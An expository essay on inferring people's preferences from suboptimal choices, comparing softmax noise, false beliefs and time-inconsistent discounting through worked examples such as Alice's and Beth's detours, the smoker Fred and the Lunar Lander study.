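# False beliefs and planning biases as rival explanations of a person's suboptimal choices

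## What does an observer have to infer from a detour?

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person values from what she does. Economists infer preferences from purchases, psychologists study how people infer them by watching one another, and engineers build preference inference into software that recommends films or driving routes. The task is hard because people don't always take the best available means to their ends. They act on false beliefs, give in to temptations they had meant to resist, and plan carelessly. An observer who ignores this can attribute the wrong goal to them.

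*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a small grid of streets and a few places to eat. Donut shop D1 is near the starting point, and an identical shop, D2, is on the short route to a Vegetarian Café. A longer route to the café passes a Noodle Shop instead of D2.

Alice skips D1 and takes the short route towards the café, but stops to eat at D2. Beth starts from the same place, takes the long route past the Noodle Shop and eats at the café.

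Alice's walk is not the best route to anything. If she wanted a donut, D1 sold the same donut a little closer to where she started. If she wanted the vegetarian meal, she stopped before reaching it. Beth does reach the café, but she walks further than she needs to.

An observer of such a walk sees the map and the person's *actions*, which are the steps she takes, and has to infer her utilities, beliefs and plan. *Utility* is a number for how much she values an outcome, before any discounting for delay. Her *beliefs* are the probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world, such as D1 being open. Her *plan* is what she intends to do at each later point. *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans's doctoral thesis (2015), adds that the mere possibility of error makes the inference harder. Even if Alice knows the streets perfectly, an observer who cannot be sure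 of that has to consider that she might not.

In what follows, a person's *goal* is the outcome available to her with the highest undiscounted utility. This definition assumes that undiscounted utility is the right standard. Someone could object that Alice really does want the donut when she is at the door of D2, and that this desire deserves as much weight as her original plan.

### Planning in reverse

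The standard approach is inverse planning, in which the observer asks which goals, put through a model of planning, would have produced the observed actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare this to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what computer graphics does. In both cases many hidden causes fit the same data, so the observer needs prior assumptions to choose among them.

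Bayes' rule does the reversing:

P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the hypothesis was before the person moved. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable these actions would be if the hypothesis were true. The observer calculates the likelihood from the model of planning, multiplies it by the prior for every hypothesis, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For Baker and colleagues a hypothesis is a goal, while for Evans and colleagues it specifies a person's utilities, her beliefs, whether and how steeply she discounts delayed outcomes, and how noisily she acts.

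The options a person passes up are also evidence. Baker and colleagues showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and paused partway to ask which of three marked goals the figure was heading for. When the figure walked around a solid wall, people rated goals A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, the same walk made people think B much less likely, since a figure heading for B could have gone through the gap. Similarly, Alice's passing D1 is evidence against her wanting donuts, provided that she knew D1 was there.

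The likelihood needs a model of planning that leaves room for mistakes. Suppose the observer assumes that Alice knows the map, values the two donut shops equally and always takes the best action. Then her walk has probability zero whether she prefers donuts or the café, and Bayes' rule has nothing left to work with. The usual repair is the softmax rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(alpha × expected utility of the action)

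The expected utility of an action is the utility of its immediate result plus the average utility of what the person expects to follow, including the results of her own later choices. The parameter alpha sets how reliably she takes the best action. At alpha = 0 she chooses at random, and as alpha grows, her probability of taking the best action approaches 1. If two actions differ by one unit of expected utility, she takes the better one about 73 percent of the time when alpha = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when alpha = 5.

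Under this rule, people make small mistakes more often than large ones, which is a reasonable first guess about people. If Alice prefers donuts, her mistake was passing D1, which added only a few steps to her walk because D1 is only slightly nearer than D2. If she prefers the café, her mistake was entering D2 and getting a meal she likes less. Unless she prefers the café only slightly, passing D1 is the smaller mistake, so an observer who allows only for noise will lean towards concluding that she prefers donuts.

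A *bias model* is an observer's assumption about how a person's planning departs from the optimum. Softmax noise is the simplest one in common use, and a lot of work on learning preferences has used only this model.

### Why noise misreads the smoker

Softmax noise has no consistent direction, so it can explain why a person occasionally misses her best option, but not why she misses it every time.

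Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose that each day is a separate choice between smoking and abstaining, and that abstaining really has the higher utility for him. The softmax probability that he smokes on a given day is then at most one half, however low alpha is, because the rule never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. The probability that he smokes thirty days in a row is at most (1/2)^30, which is less than one in a billion. The rival hypothesis, that he likes smoking better, can give the same thirty days a probability close to 1. An observer using Bayes' rule is therefore almost certain to conclude that he prefers to smoke. More data makes the error worse, because each further day of smoking at least doubles the odds in favor of the wrong hypothesis.

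This observer will also look successful, because she predicts that he will smoke tomorrow and he does. Evans and colleagues stress that a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. That failure matters to anyone who wants to help the smoker get what he wants, though it would hardly matter for forecasting cigarette sales.

An observer can infer the smoker's wish to quit from his actions as well as his words. The blog post *What are biases anyway* distinguishes revealed preferences, which an observer infers from actions by assuming full rationality, from stated preferences, which she infers from a person's words by assuming they are accurate. Someone who trusts only revealed preferences will dismiss what the smoker says and conclude from his thirty cigarettes that he wants to keep smoking. But people who are trying to quit also buy nicotine patches and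 throw their cigarettes away, which would be strange if they merely liked to smoke.

In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues stipulate that their smoker, Fred, is not misinformed. He has tried to quit several times, knows the health effects in full and has learned from experience what the cravings are like. One could still say that Fred briefly comes to believe, before each cigarette, that smoking is worth it. Evans and colleagues answer that a change of belief requires some new observation, and Fred has made none. A craving changes what he wants but gives him no information about the world. That seems right about most cravings, though it assumes a clear distinction between wanting and believing that some philosophers would contest.

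*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The reply is plausible for most cravings, though it depends on a clean line between wanting and believing.")*

The same textbook works through a milder case numerically. A person has ten days to finish a task and keeps putting it off. One observer assumes that the person chooses optimally, apart from softmax noise. Another also allows that the person may be a procrastinator who always expects to start tomorrow. With two days left, the noise-only observer is almost certain that the task is worth less to the person than the effort, and gives a last-minute finish a probability of 0.005. The other observer gives it about 0.2, since the person may not care about the task or may be too lazy even at the end. When the person does finish at the last minute, the noise-only observer has to conclude instead that she valued the task highly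 all along and acts almost at random. The other observer mainly raises the estimate of how much the task was worth to her.

Attributing a person's choice to noise also implies that their other choices are noisy. If a low alpha explains Fred's smoking, he should also make mistakes in the rest of his life, and there is no evidence in the story that he does.

### Three fields, one problem

Economists reached this question through data on choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces their work to Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of single choices and John Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. In these models, the softmax rule is called the multinomial logit, and the chooser makes no mistakes. She responds to influences that she can see but the observer cannot. If those influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped,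 her choices follow the softmax formula from the observer's point of view. Alice may therefore have had a good reason to enter D2, such as a sudden downpour. The choice probabilities are the same whether the softmax rule describes errors or unseen reasons, but her stop is a mistake only if it describes errors.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that we expect others to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs, and György Gergely and colleagues found in 1995 that infants have a similar expectation of moving shapes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this idea into a probabilistic model in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). Their 2009 paper opens with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. A model that gives her a single fixed destination can explain the turn only as noise, so Baker and colleagues also try models in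 which she changes her mind or has an errand on the way. They assume throughout that the walker sees the whole maze, so their models cannot attribute a detour to a false belief about it.

In machine learning the motive was practical, because it is hard to write down a reward that would make a robot scramble an egg properly. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, recovers a reward from demonstrations instead. The method now works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that Google fitted to 110 million trips. According to them, both traditions start by assuming that people maximise expected reward, so Alice is a problem for both.

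### The rival explanations

Alice may have had a false belief. If she did not know about D1, or thought it was closed, then D2 was the nearest place she thought she could get a donut. Beth may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

Temptation is another explanation for the same steps. Alice sets out intending to reach the café, but when she gets close to D2, she prefers the donut to the better meal further on. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route to avoid D2.

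The detour could instead be the result of faulty planning. Alice may have looked only a few steps ahead or made a mistake at a corner, and Beth may never have considered the short route.

There may also have been no error. Alice may prefer D2 to D1, even if the observer assumed the shops were identical, and Beth may enjoy long walks. People do have such preferences, so an observer cannot rule them out in advance. But the observer also cannot assume them too freely, because any route is optimal for someone who prefers exactly that route.

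## How does a false belief produce a choice that looks like a mistake?

Suppose Beth took the long route for noodles, not knowing that the Noodle Shop was closed. Someone who knew about the closure would have taken the short route, so her walk looks like a mistake. But she planned well, because she picked the best route given what she believed.

### Planning from a belief

Evans and colleagues model such a person by giving a competent planner a probability distribution, p(s), over the states s that the world might be in. For Beth's purposes there are two states, one with the Noodle Shop open and one with it closed. When she makes an observation, o, she revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

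p(s | o) ∝ p(o | s) × p(s)

Here p(o | s) is the likelihood of the observation. Say she starts 60 percent confident that the shop is open and then notices from the corner that its sign is dark. If the sign is dark 80 percent of the time when the shop is closed and 20 percent of the time when it is open, her confidence falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27 percent.

She then values each action a by averaging over the states she thinks possible:

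EU(a) = Σ p(s | o) × [U(s, a) + F(s, a)]

The sum runs over the states, and U and F are the immediate and later parts of expected utility. When Beth works out F, she allows for what she may learn on the way, so her plan can include going on to the café if she finds the shop closed. She takes the action with the highest expected utility or, under the softmax rule, usually takes it. A person who knows the truth would use the same formula but put all the probability on the true state, so the only error in Beth's calculation is in her probabilities, p(s).

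### What the long route reveals

Give the café a utility of 6 and the noodles a utility of U, and let the longer route cost 1 in extra walking whether Beth gets her noodles or ends up at the café. She thinks the shop is open with probability p. The short route is worth 6 to her, and the long route is worth

pU + (1 − p) × 6 − 1

because she can still eat at the café if the shop is closed. The long route is therefore better when p(U − 6) is greater than 1.

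If U = 10, she should go by the Noodle Shop whenever p is above 0.25. If U = 8, she needs p above 0.5. If U = 7, the long route is never better, since she only breaks even at p = 1. After seeing the dark sign, she would go back to the short route if U were 8, but not if U were 10.

An observer who sees Beth take the long route, and who trusts her planning, can infer that p(U − 6) exceeds 1, but not the separate values of p and U. Beth would take the same steps if she mildly preferred noodles and was nearly certain the shop was open, or if she strongly preferred them and thought it was probably closed.

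What the walk implies about Beth's tastes depends on what the observer knows about her belief. Suppose the observer is choosing between U = 8 and U = 10 and considers every value of p equally likely. The walk then has a 50 percent chance if U = 8 and a 75 percent chance if U = 10, so it favours U = 10 by three to two. If the observer learns that Beth was nearly sure the shop was open, the walk favours neither value, because she would have walked in both cases. If she gave the shop only a 30 percent chance of being open, she would have walked only if U = 10.

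In that last case Beth had no false belief. She correctly thought the shop was probably closed, but she liked noodles enough to take the chance. A walk to a closed shop therefore doesn't prove that she had a false belief. Evans and colleagues count Beth as falsely believing the shop is open only if p is above 0.85. At that level of confidence, a utility of a little under 7.2 for noodles is enough to justify the walk. When they fitted their full model to a walk like hers, a strong belief that the shop was open went together with a high utility for noodles. If she did not believe it was open, the walk gave no information about how much she liked noodles, and the observer had to explain it by noise or by her wish to avoid D2.

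Alice's stop at D2 has the same kind of explanation if she did not know that D1 was open. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walk, and one wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". This explanation works only if Alice could not see D1, because otherwise she would have known from its lit window that it was open.

The observer may also not know the true state of the world. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a formula for inferring a person's goal together with the whole history of her beliefs, then simplifies it by assuming that she always knows the true state. Under that assumption, if the observer knows that Beth wants noodles but not whether the shop is open, her walk there is evidence that it is open. The observer can learn about the streets by watching her, but can never conclude that she was wrong about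 them. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that chooses a model of the person automatically, by proposing one and adjusting it. The model includes a belief separate from the true state if she sees only part of the scene.

### Mistakes about what actions do

Beth was wrong about the state of the world. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do, as when a driver brakes on ice and expects the car to stop. (They can be wrong about their own future choices too, which matters for temptation.)

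The first two kinds of belief are not sharply distinct, because the slipperiness of the road can be treated as one more unknown state. In practice, they tend to differ in how widely they matter and how easily a person can check them. A driver can look at a shop's door to see whether it is open, and the answer matters only on that street. How the car responds to its brakes affects every trip, and the driver can learn this only by braking and seeing what happens.

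Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring beliefs about what actions do. The difficulty is that a recording of someone's actions shows what happened after each one, but not what she expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues recover her expectations from her choices on tasks where they already know what she wants. They assume that she follows the softmax rule, with alpha set at 1 and this value for each action:

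Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the known reward, γ is a discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state, s′. The average uses T(s′ | s, a), the probability she *thinks* action a has of leading from s to s′. Any candidate T therefore implies a probability for each action she might take. The algorithm searches for the T that makes her recorded actions most probable. An observer can then use T to infer what she wants on a new task.

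A single known task is not enough to infer T, the person's beliefs about what her actions do. If she was always heading for the same target, the algorithm can return a T in which every action leads straight to that target, which makes anything she does look sensible. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, so that the same T has to explain her attempts to reach many different targets. They also try a prior that limits T to outcomes that some action could really produce.

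The first tests of the method used simulated people whose beliefs could be set. On a grid of 49 squares, one simulated user confused the four direction buttons, so she might press a button expecting to go left and move down instead. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she knew the buttons, could not recover her rewards. Once the algorithm had learned what she believed each button did, the same technique recovered her rewards accurately. In another simulation, the user steered an object as though inertia did not exist, so she kept overshooting or circling the target. The algorithm correctly identified that belief from her attempts.

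Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. Reddy and colleagues looked for the game physics that would make this play closest to optimal, and the physics they found ran slower than the real game's.

They used this result to build an assistant. When a player pressed a button, the software calculated where that action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster came closest to that result in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, in an order that varied between people. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" was 5.25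 on a seven-point scale with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

The experiment gives good evidence that a slower version of the game predicts these players' actions better than the real physics does, but weaker evidence that the players *believed* the game worked that way. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions might play the same way, and would also benefit from an assistant that slowed the craft down. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too much to compute, which would be limited planning rather than a false belief. The learned physics was the same from player to player, but that does not show which explanation is right, since people might share a misconception about gravity or a limit on how fast they can respond.

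### Estimating the belief and the reward together

Reddy and colleagues knew what their players wanted because they had told them the rules. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) groups the method with others that depend on records of behaviour on tasks with known rewards. Such records are easy to collect for a video game but much harder for everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch.

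Without them, an observer has to estimate the reward and the belief together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) started from the premise that a person's policy depends on both, but Reddy and colleagues note that its experiments constrained the person's beliefs to match reality. When they adapted this approach to the user with the mixed-up buttons, it did better than chance but much worse than their own method.

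Rawat and Rust show that a person's choices fall far short of determining her rewards and beliefs. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a complete description of how she chooses in every state consists of 20 independent numbers. By their count, her rewards, beliefs and discount factor consist of 321. Economists often close this gap by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. That assumption is convenient, but it rules out in advance that a false belief explains Beth's walk.

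The gap also shrinks if the observer knows the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each direction would affect their chances of winning.

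Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a middle course. They estimate the reward and the person's picture of the world at the same time, choosing the pair that gives the highest average value of

log P(a | s) + λ log T(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the state that really followed. The first term rewards a good fit to her actions. The second rewards a picture of the world that agrees with what happened, and λ sets how much this counts. With λ at zero, the observer can explain an action equally well by supposing that the person valued the result highly or that she was too optimistic about getting it. This is Beth's trade-off between U and p in a more general form. Raising λ favours the first explanation, and a very large λ comes close to assuming that she knows the truth. So the method gives an answer, but it depends on how well informed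 the observer took her to be at the start.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the same uncertainty, that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation. An observer who cannot separate Beth's U from her p might still be able to predict her route tomorrow, provided neither has changed.

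### What a false belief predicts

If a false belief explains one of a person's choices, her other choices should fit the same belief. Someone who wrongly thinks the Noodle Shop is open may arrange to meet a friend there. Someone who steers as if there were no inertia will overshoot both left and right. A softmax noise model does not predict this pattern, because it treats each error as independent of the others.

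Beth should also change her plan when she learns the truth. She gives up on noodles when she finds the shop closed, and if she expects it to be closed again tomorrow, she will take the short route. Fred, the smoker, already knows the health effects, so he has nothing comparable to learn. Giving a person the missing information is therefore an obvious way to test whether a false belief explains their choice.

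How quickly a person corrects a false belief depends on the belief. A closed door is easy to interpret, but a player who crashes in Lunar Lander learns only that something went wrong, not what. Without the assistant, players rated the statement "I improved over time" an average of 3.08 on the seven-point scale, slightly below neutral. People may be just as slow to correct their optimism about how much free time they will have next month.

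The way a person's choices change as she learns can reveal what she wants. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows the odds has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. Someone who is mistaken about the odds will tend to press the same button again if she likes the fruit it gave her and switch if she doesn't, so her choices reveal which fruit she prefers.

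Giles and Chan also simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions. An observer who wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was fixed ended up giving the true reward little more than its initial 4 percent probability. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that both Evans and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues assume a fixed policy. This seems a more serious limitation for Reddy and colleagues, whose players never change their beliefs about the physics, than for Evans and colleagues, whose walkers revise their beliefs about the streets when they see something new.

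A person's beliefs can also change without new evidence, because she forgets. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models someone who plans well from a decaying memory, such as a person who searches for a mislaid phone in unlikely places. At each step she recomputes her belief from everything she remembers, so a corrupted memory can alter her view of the present. The method was tested in simulations of a T-shaped maze, where the agent had to remember an object and turn towards its match. It took the agent's goal as known and recovered the agent's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps.

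Forgetting is an exception to the earlier claim that Fred's beliefs change only when he observes something new. But a false belief caused by forgetting probably doesn't explain his smoking, since he would have to forget the health effects before each cigarette and remember them afterward to regret it.

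## How does time-inconsistent discounting lead a person off her own best path?

Fred knows what smoking does to him, so a false belief about the world does little to explain why he smokes. He may instead be *time-inconsistent*, meaning he makes plans and later abandons them even though he has learned nothing new. Most people have done this when they planned in the evening to get up early and then wanted to sleep in the next morning. Alice may likewise have set out for the café intending to go there and changed her mind at D2.

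In the standard explanation, people *discount* delayed outcomes, giving them less weight the further off they are. Some ways of discounting make a person's preferences change simply because time passes.

### A preference that reverses

Evans and colleagues describe someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 after 31 days to $100 after 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The only difference is that both payments are now 30 days closer, since the amounts and the one-day wait between them are the same.

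Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It gives an outcome at delay d the weight

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. If k = 1 and she counts delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55 to her, which is much less than $100 now. From a month away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so she prefers to wait. A one-day wait that starts today halves the weight of the money, but a one-day wait that starts in a month reduces it by only about 3 percent. She switches when the smaller payment is nine days away, since 100/10 equals 110/11. Few people are this impatient, but any k above 0.1 gives a reversal.

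Exponential discounting never leads a person off her own best path. It gives an outcome d days away the weight δ^d, where δ is between 0 and 1, so each extra day of delay multiplies the weight by δ. The choice between $100 and $110 a day later therefore always depends on how 100 compares with 110δ, whether the first payment is due today or next month. In an example from Crawford's lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics* (2012), an exponential discounter who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks. The economist Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that no other discount function has this consistency, according to the textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*.

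An exponential discounter who knew the streets and made no errors would therefore never take Alice's walk. If such a discounter preferred the donut to the café when she reached D2, she would already have preferred it when she set out, and would have gone to D1 to get the same donut sooner.

Exponential discounting also fits ordinary impatience badly. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, a short review of the economics, imagine a man who cares 1 percent more about his utility today than tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, he would give the same day next year a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, relative to today. Nobody cares forty times as much about today as about a day next year, so even a slight preference for today over tomorrow is evidence against the exponential model.

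### Extra weight on the present

Economists mostly use a simpler form called *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting. An outcome that arrives now has a weight of 1, and an outcome at any later delay d has the weight

β × δ^d

Here δ is the ordinary long-run discount factor, and β is an extra discount factor on everything that is not immediate. The formula reduces to exponential discounting when β = 1, and the person has a *present bias* when β is below 1.

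If β = 0.8 and δ = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $88 to the person today, so she takes $100 now. A month ahead, she values the $110 at $88 and the $100 at $80, so she prefers to wait. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, she switches to the $100 only when it is available immediately, whereas under the hyperbola with k = 1 she switched nine days earlier.

Choices about money are convenient examples but poor evidence of how people discount. People discount the enjoyment or the effort, and a payment can arrive long before they spend it. Someone with savings can take the $110 tomorrow and still buy what she wants today. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, who compared choices about money with choices about when to do unpleasant work and found present bias only for the work.

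She may also take the $100 because she doubts that the $110 will ever arrive. If she thinks any promised payment has a 15 percent chance of falling through, $110 tomorrow is worth 93.5 to her and she takes the $100. From a month away she doubts both payments equally and prefers the larger one. Her choices reverse just as a hyperbolic discounter's would, but a belief is responsible. (Noisy guesses about the future can imitate the hyperbolic curve too.)

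Some researchers try to remove this doubt by delaying every payment, so that none is immediate. But if present bias concerns only what happens *now*, the delay also removes the bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that when such experiments find little departure from exponential discounting, their results support the quasi-hyperbolic form over the hyperbola. They also concede that few studies have compared the two forms directly.

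### What a planner expects of herself

A discount function does not by itself determine a route. Before Alice can put a value on the short route, she has to predict what she will do when she reaches D2. Evans and colleagues build that prediction into the expected utility of an action:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here s is where she is, a is what she does there, and d is how far in the future she would do it. The next place is s′, and a′ is the action she expects to take when she gets there. Let C(s, d) stand for the choice that the softmax rule gives at s when she weighs her options from a delay of d. There are two ways for her to predict a′:

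- A *naive* agent predicts a′ from C(s′, d + 1).
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts a′ from C(s′, 0).

The formulas for the naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay used to predict later choices. The naive agent carries the delay forward, so she expects to weigh the options later as if they were still in the future, as she does now. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, because the choice will be immediate by the time she makes it. She still discounts the result at delay d + 1, as the naive agent does, so she is no more patient. Both agents act when d is zero, so only the sophisticated agent predicts her own choices correctly.

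### Alice's route and Beth's

Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate utility, which the person receives on arrival, and a delayed utility, which she receives one step later. This lets them model food that is tempting at first and regretted afterwards. If a donut gives +10 on arrival and −10 later, while the café gives −10 on arrival and +20 later, then without discounting the donut totals 0 and the café totals 10, so the café is the goal of anyone with these utilities. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend a similar standard, which they call *long-run utility* and calculate by setting β to 1. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on this standard.

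Let k = 1, and let each step of the walk add 1 to the delay. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Where she eats | Steps away | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 |
| D2 | 3 | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 |
| Café, short route | 5 | −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19 |
| Café, long route | 7 | −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97 |

Suppose also that alpha is high enough to ignore noise, that D1 is down a side street, that nobody turns back, and that anyone who reaches the café eats there. The last two assumptions matter because the meal is worth only −10 + 20/2 = 0 at the café door, so a walker who was free to leave might go back for a donut.

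From the start, the café by the short route has the highest value, 1.19, and the donut at D2 is worth only 0.50. Alice is naive, so she takes the short route and expects to walk past D2. At D2's door, however, the donut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5, while the café, two steps further on, is worth −10/3 + 20/4 = 1.67. She goes in and eats the donut, which is the worst of the four outcomes by the values she had when she set out.

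Her preference changed just before she reached the door. One step away from D2, the donut was worth 1.67 to her and the café 1.50. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, she takes the same path but changes her mind later. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, the donut is worth 0 to her until she reaches the door, where it is worth 6 and the café 4.

Beth has the same utilities and the same k, but she is sophisticated. She predicts that at D2's door she will compare 5 with 1.67 and go in, so she expects the short route to end at D2 and values it at 0.50. The long route is worth 0.97 and D1 is worth 0.83, so she takes the long route, walking two extra steps to get her vegetarian meal.

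Beth's foresight does not guarantee that she reaches the café. If the long route took nine steps, it would be worth −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82, slightly less than D1, and she would go straight to D1 for a donut. She would do the same if the long route were closed. An observer who saw her walk directly to the nearest donut shop would have no reason to suspect that she preferred the café.

### How much must she like the café?

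Both walks require the café to be better than a donut, but not too much better. Keep all the other numbers and let R be the café's delayed utility, which was 20 above. Alice sets out for the café only if

−10/6 + R/7 > 0.83

which means that R is above 17.5. She gives in at D2 only if

5 > −10/3 + R/4

which means that R is below about 33.3. Above that figure she walks past the donut and finishes the trip.

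Beth takes the long route only if R is above 18.75, since otherwise she would prefer D1, and below 33.3, since otherwise she could trust herself on the short route. If R is 18, Alice still sets out for the café and ends up at D2, while Beth goes straight to D1.

The range of possible utilities for the café can be much narrower. If a donut gives 10 on arrival with no regret afterwards, and the café also gives all its utility on arrival, then the café's utility must be between 20 and 30 to explain Alice's walk and between 26.7 and 30 to explain Beth's.

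An observer who knew k could therefore learn a good deal about Beth's tastes from a single walk, but in practice the observer has to infer k too. With the original utilities, Beth's route is consistent with any k from a little under 0.5 to about 1.4. If k is lower, she can resist the donut, and if it is higher, she goes to D1. When Evans and colleagues fitted their model to her walk, the best explanations paired steeper discounting with a higher utility for the café. The observer therefore learns only about a combination of k and the utilities, as with Beth's taste for noodles and her confidence that the shop was open.

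### The same tastes and three different films

The distinction between naive and sophisticated planners goes back to Strotz and Pollak, but economists usually assumed one or the other without comparing them. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) worked out how people with identical preferences would behave differently if only their foresight differed.

In one example, a person has a coupon for a single film. The local cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after and the best in the fourth week. She values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. If she has no present bias, she waits for the best film.

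Now suppose that β = 1/2 and δ = 1. If she is naive, she skips the first two films because she expects to see the best one, and half of 13 is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday, she uses her coupon on the great film because 8 now is more than 6.5 later.

If she is sophisticated, she works backwards. She knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second Saturday would get her only the great film, at half its value, or 4. The good film is worth 5, so she would give in then too. On the first Saturday, waiting is therefore worth half of 5, or 2.5. She watches the mediocre film, which is worth 3, and her accurate prediction of her own choices leaves her worse off than the naive person.

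Foresight helps when the unpleasant part comes first. Suppose instead that she normally goes to the cinema every Saturday but has to miss one of the next four films, which get better each week, to write a report. With no present bias, she would miss the first, mediocre film. The naive person puts the report off each week because missing a better film next week always seems less painful than missing today's, and she ends up missing the best one. The sophisticated person puts it off once. On the second Saturday she realises that if she delays again, she will keep delaying until the last week, so she writes the report and misses the good film.

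An observer who assumed that each person used the coupon on her favourite film would conclude that the three people have different tastes, when their tastes are the same. To correct the mistake, the observer would need to know both whether each person is present-biased and how she expected to behave later.

Alice's donut comes close to what O'Donoghue and Rabin call a "temptation trap", something very tempting whose later harm outweighs the pleasure. The harm from her donut only cancels out the pleasure. A sophisticated person may avoid such a trap while a naive person with the same preferences falls into it. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that when rewards are immediate, neither type is always better off.

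### Naivety as a false belief about oneself

Alice and Beth have the same values and discount in the same way, but they hold different beliefs about their own later choices, and Alice's belief is false. When she sets out, she thinks she will walk past D2. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise describe naive people as having "incorrect perceptions" of their future behaviour.

The false-belief explanation and the temptation explanation therefore overlap. Alice's detour depends on both her discounting and her false belief. She would eat at the café if she did not discount, and she would take Beth's route if she discounted but predicted her own choices correctly. Beth's detour involves no false belief, unless she went that way for noodles.

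Evans and colleagues model the two kinds of error separately. The distribution p(s) covers the state of the world, such as which shops are open, and a separate variable sets whether the person is naive or sophisticated. Alice can therefore know everything about the streets and still be wrong about herself. She revises her belief about a shop when she sees a dark sign, but the model gives her no way to revise her view of herself, even after giving in at D2 every day for a year.

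That is probably too strict, since people sometimes notice their own habits. But such beliefs can last surprisingly long. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that people predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet or quit smoking tomorrow, and then fail to do it. Fred could likewise believe each evening that tomorrow will be different.

A person can also be *partially naive*, knowing that she will be tempted but underestimating how strongly. Suppose Alice has k = 1 but expects that at D2 she will choose as though k were 0.4. She then predicts that the donut will be worth 2.86 at the door and the café 3.54, so she sets out on the short route, confident that she can resist. She takes the same walk as someone who foresees no temptation at all.

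Most economists who modelled time inconsistency before 1999 assumed full sophistication. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest they did so because sophistication amounts to rational expectations about one's own behaviour. They thought that real people show both sophistication and naivety, since some book themselves into alcohol clinics while others keep overestimating their willpower. By 2015 they reported a growing body of research in which models with at least some naivety explained behaviour better. Measuring how naive people are had proved harder, because it takes data on choices that reveal what people predict about themselves.

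A person can also be wrong about her future self without any present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists sometimes confuse present bias with *projection bias*, people's mistakes about their future tastes. Alice may have had a snack before she left home and failed to foresee how hungry she would be when she reached D2. Her false belief would again be about herself, this time about her appetite, and she could hold it without discounting the future at all.

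## How does noisy or limited planning produce a detour?

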